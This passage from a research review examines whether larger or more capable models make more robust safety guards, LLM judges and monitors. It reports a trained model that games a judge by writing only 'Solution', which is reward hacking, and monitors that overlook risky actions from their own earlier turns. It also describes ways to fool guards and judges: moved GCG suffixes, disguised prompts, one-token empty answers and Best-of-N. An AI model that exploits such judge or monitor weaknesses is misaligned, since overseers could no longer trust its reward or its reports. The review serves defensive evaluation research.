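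| RandomToken | GCG, a stronger attack | Success against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%; larger models gained less |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG nine tenths of the way through | Large models kept most of their robustness; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG at the beginning | No size resisted reliably |

The fourth row is the best evidence that capability helps a guard generalise, because large models seem to have learned something broader than distrusting the last few words. But moving the same attack to the beginning of the text, which a person would hardly consider a new idea, defeated models of every size.

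The third row is somewhat uncertain because the 2024 version reported the opposite, that training on RandomToken protected only the larger models against GCG. That version tested models only up to about a billion parameters and used a much shorter run of GCG. The later result is probably more reliable, but the reversal shows how much such findings can depend on the strength of the test.

Other kinds of guard have the same weakness. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studied models that score texts, including reward models, whose scores are used to train chatbots. Training against one type of attack, such as swapped words, often failed to protect against others, such as inserted sentences. Combining several types of training worked better, and sometimes beat a method designed for the attack being tested. It also made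 the reward models harder to exploit when the researchers used them to train a chatbot, but each gain depended on someone having thought of the relevant type of attack.

### When attacker and defender both spend more

Howe and colleagues also asked whether attackers or defenders gain if both keep adding compute. For each model size, they plotted how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time, as a function of the compute used for adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples, and the slope of the curve shows how well the defence scales.

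With a slope of *s*, multiplying the training compute by *k* multiplies the required attack compute by *k*ˢ. At a slope of 1, doubling the training compute doubles the compute an attacker needs. At a slope of one half, the defender has to quadruple the training compute to get the same effect. Every model size in the study had a slope below 1, so if both sides doubled their compute, attacks succeeded more often. The slopes were even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

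The authors nevertheless think that defenders may gain the advantage at large model sizes, because the curves for larger models lie higher and further to the left. For a given amount of training, larger models take more compute to attack. A developer can therefore make attacks harder by using a larger model, as well as by training the current one more. If the pattern continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will take more compute than defending it.

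This is an extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and compute is only one way to measure an attacker's effort. Every automated attempt has to run the model, so attacking a larger model takes more compute even if it is no harder to fool. This doesn't explain the whole effect, because larger models were usually also harder to attack relative to their own pretraining compute. But someone who finds a clever way to phrase a request doesn't need an automated search. The experiment held the attacker's method fixed to make size the main variable, so it cannot show how a larger guard would fare against inventive people who change their method. A spam filter built on Pythia is also very different from a guard built on a frontier model.

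### Guard families that come in several sizes

Some developers now release the same safety classifier in several sizes, which allows rougher versions of the experiment on real ones. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, comes in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives their average F1 scores on English requests as 88.1, 89.3 and 90.0, respectively. F1 combines precision with the share of harmful items caught, and 100 is perfect. The largest version, about 13 times the size of the smallest, scored about two points higher on ordinary inputs.

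Even this gain depends on how borderline content is counted. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which users can treat as safe (loose mode) or unsafe (strict mode), and the report's averages use whichever mode did better on each benchmark. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing guard, scored the modes separately on a multilingual test. As model size increased, Qwen3Guard's score rose from 82.6 to 86.8 and then 87.1 in loose mode, but fell from 79.9 to 79.6 and then 78.9 in strict mode. The larger models may have been better at identifying harmful content, but their strict-mode classifications did not match the benchmark's labels more closely.

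*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) tested three classifier families on Russian requests, both plain and disguised with tricks such as odd capitals, inserted symbols and the wrong keyboard layout. It reports false alarms separately from misses, a distinction that a single score hides.

| Guard | Parameters | Plain: false alarms | Plain: misses | Disguised: false alarms | Disguised: misses |
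|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 7% | 14% | 12% | 21% |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 4% | 9% | 4% | 18% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 3% | 8% | 5% | 15% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 billion | 3% | 12% | 5% | 31% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 3% | 10% | 3% | 21% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 9% | 32% | 13% | 27% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 2% | 43% | 8% | 38% |

In the first two families, the largest model missed fewer harmful requests than the smallest without raising more false alarms, so it was a better guard on this test. Among the guard families, these two provide the most direct support for automatic improvement. The larger Llama Guard 3 missed more harmful requests than the smaller one and raised fewer false alarms, as one would expect from a more permissive threshold. But every guard faced the same disguises, so the test provides little evidence of how the guards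 would perform against an attacker who adapts.

Oblakov and colleagues' own 0.6-billion-parameter guard missed 5% of the plain requests and 13% of the disguised ones, fewer than the largest Qwen3Guard missed. They had trained it on Russian text and on similar disguises. It also raised false alarms on 13% of the harmless disguised requests. The team had used this test set during development, so the comparison is biased in the guard's favor. Still, the result suggests that relevant training data can make up for a large difference in size.

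Larger classifiers sometimes appear to perform worse than smaller ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts and found that smaller models scored higher in two families. Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion parameters and 48.4% with 8 billion, but the two models differed mainly in strictness. The small model caught 58% of the harmful prompts and falsely flagged 36% of the harmless ones, while the large model caught 22% and falsely flagged 3%. Subtracting false alarms from catches gives 22 and 19 points, so they were about equally good at telling the two groups apart. Strictness is a less convincing explanation for the gap in Google's ShieldGemma, where the model with 2 billion parameters caught 45% of the harmful prompts with a 6% false alarm rate, and the one with 9 billion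 caught 32% with a 4% rate.

Young also wrote 145 new prompts, most of which hid a harmful purpose behind a professional pretext. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard dropped from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The model may have seen some public prompts in training, or may have learned their style. The new prompts are also debatable, since one asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people would consider harmless. The drop is still much bigger than any gain from size in the public benchmarks, so those benchmarks are a poor way to predict how a larger guard will handle new attacks.

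Two further experiments compare the gain from size with the gain from training. *UniGuard* (2026) trained guards to handle unfamiliar input formats and found that replacing a 0.6-billion-parameter base model with one of 4 or 8 billion parameters improved them only marginally. *StepSafe* (2026) trained a guard to intervene at the right moment. Without this training, doubling the base model from 4 to 8 billion parameters raised the guard's combined score by 7.4 points. The training raised the score by 24.5 points at 4 billion parameters and by 18.5 points at 8 billion.

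In the *StepSafe* experiment, the larger model had an advantage that the combined score doesn't show. Before any special training, using the larger base model cut the attack success rate from 33.3% to 22.7%. Training the smaller model cut the rate only to 27.6%. Training the larger model lowered its rate only to 21.7%, and helped mostly by reducing interference with legitimate work.

Rewording a text is another way to test a guard without a sophisticated attacker. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) measured whether guards gave the same safety score to paraphrases of the same text. Small and larger guards were inconsistent in much the same way, and training them for consistency helped both.

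### More thinking time instead of more parameters

Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers, which uses more computation each time the model runs (inference-time compute). *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning also makes OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini more robust to attacks. The models received no adversarial training for these tasks and no information about the attacks. Any gain in robustness would therefore be an automatic result of longer reasoning, which also improves mathematics and coding.

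On tasks with clear rules, the success rate of most kinds of attack fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers, where the attacker tried to make it give a different answer. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page containing planted instructions. Stronger attacks succeeded more often. A few attacks also became more successful at first as the model reasoned a little longer, apparently because it needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all.

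For requests for harmful information, longer reasoning helped against a standard collection of known jailbreaks. But an automated attacker that learned from its failures usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. The attacker often removed the harmful purpose from a request and asked for general information on the same subject. The judge grading the attacks counted an answer as a success for the attacker even though the model's policy might allow it. Zaremba and colleagues therefore blame unclear rules more than weak robustness. They compare the model to a court judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with time to think but cannot fix a law full of loopholes.

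The study also had forty human testers attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts for each success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference between the three middle levels. If the attempts were independent, the chance of success per attempt fell from about 9% to 4%. Prompts that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. The extra reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts attackers needed, which is useful but far from enough to stop someone who can keep trying.

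Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied each model's reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens by forcing it to stop or continue. With the longest reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 75% of the time, up from 35%, and kept a secret contained in its instructions about 80% of the time, up from 60%. Refusals of harmful requests did not clearly increase, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them throughout.

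A safety classifier's task resembles the harmful-request task more than the arithmetic task. It has to decide where a policy's boundary lies, and attackers look for requests near that boundary. These results are therefore less encouraging for a guard that decides whether a chemistry question is dangerous than for a monitor that checks whether an agent has broken an explicit rule.

Wu and colleagues also found that longer reasoning can make a model less robust when attackers can read the reasoning. A model may consider harmful material before deciding to leave it out of its answer, and each additional token is another chance for such material to appear. When the researchers checked the reasoning for planted instructions, the robustness of one 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. This matters most if the attacker wants information in the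 reasoning, such as a password or dangerous instructions. A guard can usually keep its reasoning private, so the problem mainly concerns the guarded model.

The benefit of longer reasoning may also depend on earlier adversarial training. In the OpenAI experiments, longer reasoning helped only a little against images that researchers had altered to mislead a model. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that more reasoning can help only if a model understands an attacked input well enough to follow the instructions it was given. They compared three models that read images and text and had received different amounts of adversarial training. An instruction to resist the attack made the most robust model much harder to attack, made no clear difference to the second and made the least robust one easier to attack. In this setting, extra computation added to the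 benefits of adversarial training.

It is still unclear how much reasoning helps guards. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) built a classifier with only 395 million parameters that gives its verdict without any written reasoning, and found that it performed about as well as a far larger guard that reasons first. The paper suggests that either reasoning adds little to this kind of classification or current benchmarks are too easy to show its benefit. Young's results on new prompts make the second explanation plausible, because a guard that scores 91% on familiar material can still fail on most requests that hide their purpose.

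## Controlled experiments on language models as judges

A safety classifier chooses among a few fixed labels, while a judge may have to decide which of two essays is better or whether a proof is correct. Such decisions draw more on the underlying model's knowledge, so judges should improve more with scale than classifiers. Larger judges generally agree more often with people and with known correct answers. Irrelevant features also affect their judgments less in many tests, though in one experiment the largest model of a family was among the easiest to fool.

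### How a judge produces a score

Most judges are generative, meaning they write their verdict as text. The prompt contains instructions, a rubric (a list of criteria), the user's question and one or more answers. The model writes a grade or names the better answer, sometimes after several paragraphs of reasoning, and a program extracts the verdict. A scoring judge outputs a single number instead of text. To make one, developers replace the last layer of a language model with one that produces the number. They then train the model on pairs of answers that people have ranked, so that the better answer gets the higher number. Developers use scoring judges of this kind, called reward models, to train chatbots.

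A generative judge can grade each answer separately or compare two answers directly, and the two methods often disagree. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested both methods on the same pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's separate grades implied the same verdict as its direct comparison for 69% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and for 33% when one model wrote them all. Grades on a coarse scale produce many ties, which may explain part of the gap.

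Researchers test judges in two ways. The first is to measure agreement with people. Raw agreement can flatter a judge, since two judges that each approve 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected from chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

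The second way is to change something that should not matter, such as the order of the answers or the length of one of them, and see whether the verdict changes. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, count only the verdicts that were right to begin with:

bias sensitivity = correct verdicts that the change makes wrong / all verdicts that were correct before the change

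This is the attack success rate over previously correct cases, applied to biases, and it helps separate bias from ignorance. For example, a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 only when the answer cites an impressive book is biased towards authority, while one that accepts it even without the citation has made an arithmetic error.

### Larger judges on the same tests

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that covers twelve biases. They started from pairs of answers that people had ranked. For most biases, a language model rewrote the worse answer to add an attractive feature, such as confident wording, citations or neat formatting, and removed the same feature from the better answer. A second model discarded pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better. Two people checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found that the better answer was still better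 in 97. For other biases, the researchers swapped the order of the answers, claimed that 90% of people preferred the worse one, or mentioned the writer's gender or race.

The table shows some of the generative judges. The accuracy after the change is calculated from the published counts of verdicts that flipped in each direction.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
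| Prometheus 7B, trained to judge | 66.1% | 46.1% | 42.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 47.6% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.8% | 65.5% | 22.2% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 79.3% | 12.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 81.8% | 10.2% |

Sensitivity understates how well the stronger models resisted bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones but also 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones, so much of its sensitivity was instability rather than bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 correct verdicts to wrong ones and only 118 wrong verdicts to correct ones.

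These models differ in much more than capability, and accuracy alone does not reliably indicate bias. Two reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B had almost identical accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, but sensitivities of 23.3% and 11.4%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the robustness of the less sensitive model's series to a larger and cleaner set of human preferences. The base models were the same size, so the gain came from work on the judge.

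To isolate the effect of size, the team trained generative and scoring judges from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size for both kinds, with and without the added biases. Generative judges became noticeably less sensitive to bias as size increased, while scoring judges had low sensitivity that barely changed with size.

However, every judge in this comparison had already gone through the team's debiasing training, which teaches a judge to rank the correct answer above attractive wrong ones. At 7 billion parameters, scoring judges had a sensitivity of 12.2% after this training, compared with 33.3% after ordinary training. Generative judges had a sensitivity of 10.8%, compared with 20.7% after the same training without the biased examples and 26.9% for the untrained model. The scoring judges may have shown no trend because training had already removed most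 of the bias that size could have removed, so the experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary scoring judge would gain from size. It does show that well-chosen training examples can reduce a small judge's bias to a level that would otherwise require a much stronger model, at least for biases that the developers have listed in advance.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested judges without special training. It compared four Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on four sets of human judgments.

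| Test | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar: a correct answer against an appealing wrong one | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% |
| PandaLM: general instructions | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena: votes by users of chatbots | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict: technical answers on a three-level scale | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% |

Increasing model size helped most on LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can look past an answer's superficial appeal. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7% between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but the next eightfold increase in size added only six points. On PandaLM, the smallest model did as well as the largest. The decline on Judge's Verdict may be due to chance, because the test has only 200 examples.

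The same study tested four successive releases from MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7, which is closer to what happens when a developer upgrades a judge to the newest version. On each of the three tests that use pairs of answers, every release scored within 2.2 percentage points of the one before, and none of the differences was statistically significant. MiniMax had designed the series with agents in mind, so the releases may have improved at tasks that matter little for judging. Across both families, only two of the study's 18 comparisons between neighbouring models showed a significant gain after correction for the number of tests. Both were between Qwen3 1.7B and 4B.

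More accurate judges were less biased. The smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its LLMBar verdicts when the two answers swapped places, while the MiniMax models changed 12% to 15%. Adding harmless filler text misled the small model in 55% of cases and the MiniMax models in about 13%. Across all eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and the rate of verdict changes after a swap was −0.96. But the newest MiniMax release changed 14.7% of its verdicts after a swap, the highest rate of the four MiniMax models.

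### Close comparisons

Telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than choosing between two good ones. Feng and colleagues measured this difference in difficulty with SAGE, a test that needs no human labels. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 models compare every pair twice, once in each order. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard set.

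| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, easy set | Inconsistent pairs, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| Qwen3 235B | 10% | 33% |
| Qwen3 4B | 13% | 39% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14% | 44% |
| Qwen3 30B | 16% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% |

A leading model was the most consistent judge, but a 4-billion-parameter model was more consistent than GPT-5 Chat. It was also more consistent than the 30-billion-parameter model from its own family, perhaps because the larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. In the older Qwen2.5 family, the 7-billion-parameter model was less consistent on the hard set than the 3-billion-parameter model, with inconsistency rates of 82% and 69% respectively.

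Inconsistency also gives a minimum number of mistakes, because contradictory verdicts cannot all be right if the six answers have a true ranking. On an average hard question, at least four of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30 verdicts would need to change to produce a coherent ranking, so at least four were wrong. For GPT-5 Chat, the minimum was almost seven.

The hard set resembles the way developers use judges in training, where the judge compares several answers from one model. If guarded models improve until most of their answers are nearly equal in quality, a judge will face more hard comparisons, and its average reliability could fall even while it improves on a fixed test. Graduate students also did worse on hard pairs, with inconsistent judgments on 33% of them compared with 15% of easy pairs. Those figures partly reflect disagreement between students, because a different student judged each ordering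 of a pair.

Feng and colleagues reduced inconsistency by 16% by having the judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair. Special training helped most small judges much more. The M-Prometheus training recipe cut the inconsistency of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the hard set from 82% to 53%, although another recipe made the 3-billion-parameter model worse.

### Judges that accept empty answers

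*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that some judges accept responses that contain no answer, even in what looks like a judge's easiest task, comparing an answer with a reference solution given in the prompt. The team submitted ten such responses to questions from five sets of reasoning problems, so every acceptance was a false positive. The responses included a colon, a blank space, the word "Solution" and "Thought process:".

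Averaged over all responses and problem sets, Qwen2.5 7B accepted 12.6% and Qwen2.5 72B accepted 66.8%. The smallest model, at 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on real answers barely agreed with human judgment (kappa 0.10). Acceptance rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

The 72-billion-parameter judge was five times as likely as the 7-billion-parameter judge to reward a colon or an empty phrase, even though it agreed more closely with human judgment on real answers (a kappa of 0.88, compared with 0.80). Someone who chose between them by their agreement with people would therefore have picked the judge that was easier to fool. This is direct evidence against a simple link between capability and robustness.

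Zhao and colleagues do not claim to know why this happens. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer, cut the larger model's false positive rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. This suggests that a capable model may solve the problem itself, find that its solution matches the reference, and approve the response without giving enough weight to what the response says. If so, greater ability at the task causes the failure.

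The pattern did not hold in other model families. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 accepted 77% of the empty responses, and the 70-billion-parameter version accepted 81%. Among the commercial models, GPT-4o accepted 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and the reasoning model o1 6.0%. Rates varied widely around these averages. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, accepted a blank space as the answer to more than half of the problems in two sets.

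Extra reasoning was an unreliable defence. When each judge reasoned before its verdict and took a majority vote over five attempts, the average fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Targeted training almost eliminated the problem. An earlier project had trained Qwen2.5 7B on 160,000 examples of checking answers against references, which already lowered the average acceptance rate to 1.1%. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 responses cut off after their first sentence, all labelled as wrong. The resulting judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses, and at most 2.9% for any combination of response and problem set. Its kappa with human judgment was 0.90, so it had not learned to reject everything.

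### Unfamiliar outputs

Developers often validate a judge on one collection of answers and then use it on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined this practice in tests of jailbreaks, where a judge decides whether an attacked model has given a harmful answer. People labelled 6,642 answers that four models produced under five kinds of attack. The researchers gave four specialised judges, including Llama Guard 3, a sample in which half the answers were harmful.

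The judges were right only slightly more than half of the time, and their accuracy depended on which attack was used on which model. When the researchers sent harmful requests without disguising them, one judge correctly judged 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Changing the judges' thresholds did not help much. For answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the probability that JailJudge scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

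These results understate a judge's accuracy over all outputs because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and kept the harmless answers that look harmful. The labels also counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would not work, and a judge with a different standard would disagree with them. But researchers count the flagged answers as successful attacks, so the errors still distort published results.

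The distortion is greatest for attacks that make many attempts. One attack, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any answer as harmful. If a judge's errors are independent and it falsely flags only 0.1% of harmless answers, it is almost certain to flag at least one in 10,000. The attack can therefore appear to succeed against a model that refused every time. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false flags.

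All four judges were older, specialised models, so the study does not show whether a stronger general model would do better. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested newer general models. Their software, from the research organisation RAND, alters answers in ways that should or should not change the grade, then checks whether the judge responds correctly. The table gives average accuracy.

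| Judge | Misuse requests (FORTRESS) | Harmful answers (HarmBench) | Student essays (PERSUADE) | Agent records (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 74% | 53% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 62% | 48% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 62% | 53% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 for agent records) | 69% | 61% | 37% | 81% |

Llama 4 Maverick, by far the cheapest model to run, did about as well as the others or better on every benchmark. The samples are too small to rank the judges with confidence, since each benchmark had only 10 to 16 original items. The gap between 91% and 81% on agent records is three records out of 32. Still, these results don't suggest that paying for a more capable judge reliably gives you a more robust one.

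Dev and colleagues also conclude that changes in layout, such as extra blank lines, hurt judges' performance more than paraphrases do. The evidence for this is mixed. On the essays, judges scored between 35% and 53% after layout changes, but they scored only 38% on a control test that left the text unchanged, so most of their errors on that benchmark came from the difficulty of grading on a six-point scale. On HarmBench, they scored between 50% and 62% after layout changes and 68% on the control, which is more consistent with a real effect of layout.

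### Do stronger judges favour their own work?

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more strongly. Other early studies found stronger self-preference in larger and more capable models. These results did not settle whether bias grows with capability, because most of the studies used tasks such as summarising and conversation, where it is hard to tell whether a model has favoured its own answer unfairly or has written the better one.

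In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested judges on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers are objectively right or wrong. Eleven judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without labels showing which model had written each answer. The better a model was at a task, the better it judged that task, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. Better models also chose their own answers more often, and were mostly right to do so. In mathematics, when exactly one of the two answers was right and Qwen2.5 72B chose its own, that choice was correct 97% of the time.

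When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5 72B still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger judges were more likely than weaker ones to make this mistake on both kinds of task, with a weaker trend in programming. So stronger judges favour their own answers more, usually with better justification, but are harder to correct when they are wrong.

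A made-up example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a weak judge gets 40 questions wrong that another model gets right, and chooses its own answer in half of those cases, which gives 20 wrong verdicts. A stronger judge gets only 20 such questions wrong but chooses its own answer 86% of the time, which gives 17 wrong verdicts. Halving the number of wrong answers has reduced the number of wrong verdicts by only 15%.

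Self-preference may not be the right name for this. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model's ability to solve a question may affect how it judges answers to it. A judge that gets a fact wrong will choose any answer with the same error, whoever wrote it. They therefore compare the usual test with judgments between answers that the judge did not write, where self-preference is impossible.

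A wrong approval harms oversight equally under either explanation, but the remedies differ. A second model of the same ability would fix an error caused by a model judging its own work, but if the cause is a false belief, the second model helps only if it does not share that belief.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the problem shrank when judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and models trained to reason at length did best. Here, a general improvement in capability made models better judges without work aimed at judging. The benefit was clearer in mathematics and programming than on factual questions, as would be expected if models can find a faulty calculation by reasoning more easily than a misremembered fact.

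A related bias affects monitors. Some coding agents review their own changes before submitting them, or assess whether their next action is safe. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared how monitors judged the same action when it appeared in the model's own earlier turns, as in real use, and when a user presented it in a new conversation. Across four sets of coding and tool-use tasks, monitors more often failed to report incorrect or risky actions when these appeared in the model's own turns.

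Telling the monitor that it had produced the action did not by itself cause the leniency, so the leniency seems to depend on where the action appears. Developers can avoid the problem by running the check in a fresh conversation. They may not realise they need to, because tests of monitors usually use fixed examples that the monitor did not produce, which makes it look more reliable than it will be in use.

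### Training against a judge

The most demanding use of a judge is to supply the reward in training. The main danger is over-optimisation, in which the judge's scores keep rising after true quality has begun to fall, as happened in experiments by Gao and colleagues.

The team ran these experiments in 2022. They needed the true quality of a huge number of answers, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human raters. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, optimised a chatbot against each of these and scored the results with the large one. They measured how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality followed two curves:

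best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Best-of-*n* means generating *n* answers and keeping the one that the judge scores highest. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In both formulas, *α* describes how much optimisation initially improves true quality, and *β* describes how quickly the judge's mistakes reduce that gain.

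For best-of-*n*, true quality peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, where the gain is *α*²/4*β*, and the gain falls to zero at *d* = *α*/*β*. *d* grows slowly with *n*, because the KL divergence is only log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Going from 16 to 4,096 samples only doubles *d*, from about 1.35 to 2.7. Under reinforcement learning, true quality peaks at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1), and training can increase *d* far beyond that point.

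The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of *α* fitted all sizes, while *β* fell as the reward model grew. Larger reward models could therefore be optimised against further before true quality declined, and true quality reached a higher peak. This improvement was automatic, since the labels and the training method stayed the same. But each tenfold increase in size changes the coefficients by only about the same amount, and true quality still peaks and then declines as long as *β* is above zero.

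The smooth curves came from judges that had all learned the same task. A general model prompted to judge can fail much more abruptly. Zhao and colleagues discovered the empty answers when one of their training runs collapsed. They were using Qwen2.5 72B to reward a model for correct solutions, and the model being trained began to write only openings such as "Solution", in fewer than 30 tokens, which the judge continued to approve.

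The false-positive rates explain why this was rewarded. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer "Solution" 90.9% of the time. A model that solves fewer than about nine in ten of the problems would therefore score higher by giving that answer than by attempting them. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it 7.6% of the time, so even a mediocre problem solver would score higher by attempting the problems. A model in training also finds this exploit easily, because many ordinary solutions begin with such phrases.

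The size of the judge therefore had opposite effects in the two studies. Larger reward models had fewer errors to exploit in the 2022 experiments, but the largest Qwen2.5 judge had an error so common and easy to reach that it outweighed everything else. For training, a judge's average accuracy matters less than whichever mistake gives the guarded model the most reward among those it can find.

Developers can repair such a mistake once they know about it, as Zhao and colleagues did with their 20,000 truncated answers. They can also train reward models against several types of attack, which made the models harder to exploit in experiments by Tamber and colleagues. Neither method covers exploits that nobody has found. Zhao and colleagues searched for phrases similar to those they had tested and found more that worked, including "mental process", which GPT-4o accepted as an answer to 16% of arithmetic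 problems. The collapsed run was easy to notice because one-word answers are obviously wrong. It would be harder to notice a model that learned to write longer and more confident answers, because it would seem to be improving while it exploited biases that JudgeBiasBench found in most judges.

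## Comparisons of capability and robustness across released models

Researchers can rarely run controlled experiments on the strongest models, because developers seldom release frontier models that differ only in size. Researchers instead measure the capability and robustness of released models and check whether the two rise together. This method covers the systems people use, but it doesn't control for other differences between them.

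A common measure of capability is GPQA, a test of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Researchers can plot each model's GPQA score against its attack success rate. The correlation coefficient *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in robustness that the line accounts for, so an R² of 0.1 means that differences in capability account for a tenth of the variation between models.

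As with upgrades to a newer base model, a correlation between capability and robustness across released models mixes the effect of capability with the effect of each developer's safety work. It can therefore overstate the benefit of capability, or hide a real benefit if the developer of a very capable model neglects safety.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten frontier models in ten languages and compared attack success with scores on a general knowledge test in the same language. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, higher knowledge scores went with fewer successful attacks (*r* = −0.47). After the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation almost vanished (*r* = −0.03), so a model that did unusually well in a language was no safer in it. Subtracting the averages also removes most of the differences in capability between models,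 so this result doesn't prove that capability has no effect on safety.

### Competitions to attack agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest comparison, a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AISI and several AI companies. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of 44 simulated jobs. They competed for $171,800 without knowing which model they were attacking. In one job, the agent was a medical clerk, and the attacker had to obtain another patient's records. In another, the attacker wrote an event listing that would make a scheduling assistant delete a year of appointments.

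A program judged attempts to make an agent take a particular action, and three language models voted on attempts where success depended on what the agent wrote. Participants could appeal to a stronger model and then to people at AISI. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, though the automated judges made some mistakes. One participant had to make an agent write French, which its rules prohibited, and passed by having it repeat "week-end" 100 times.

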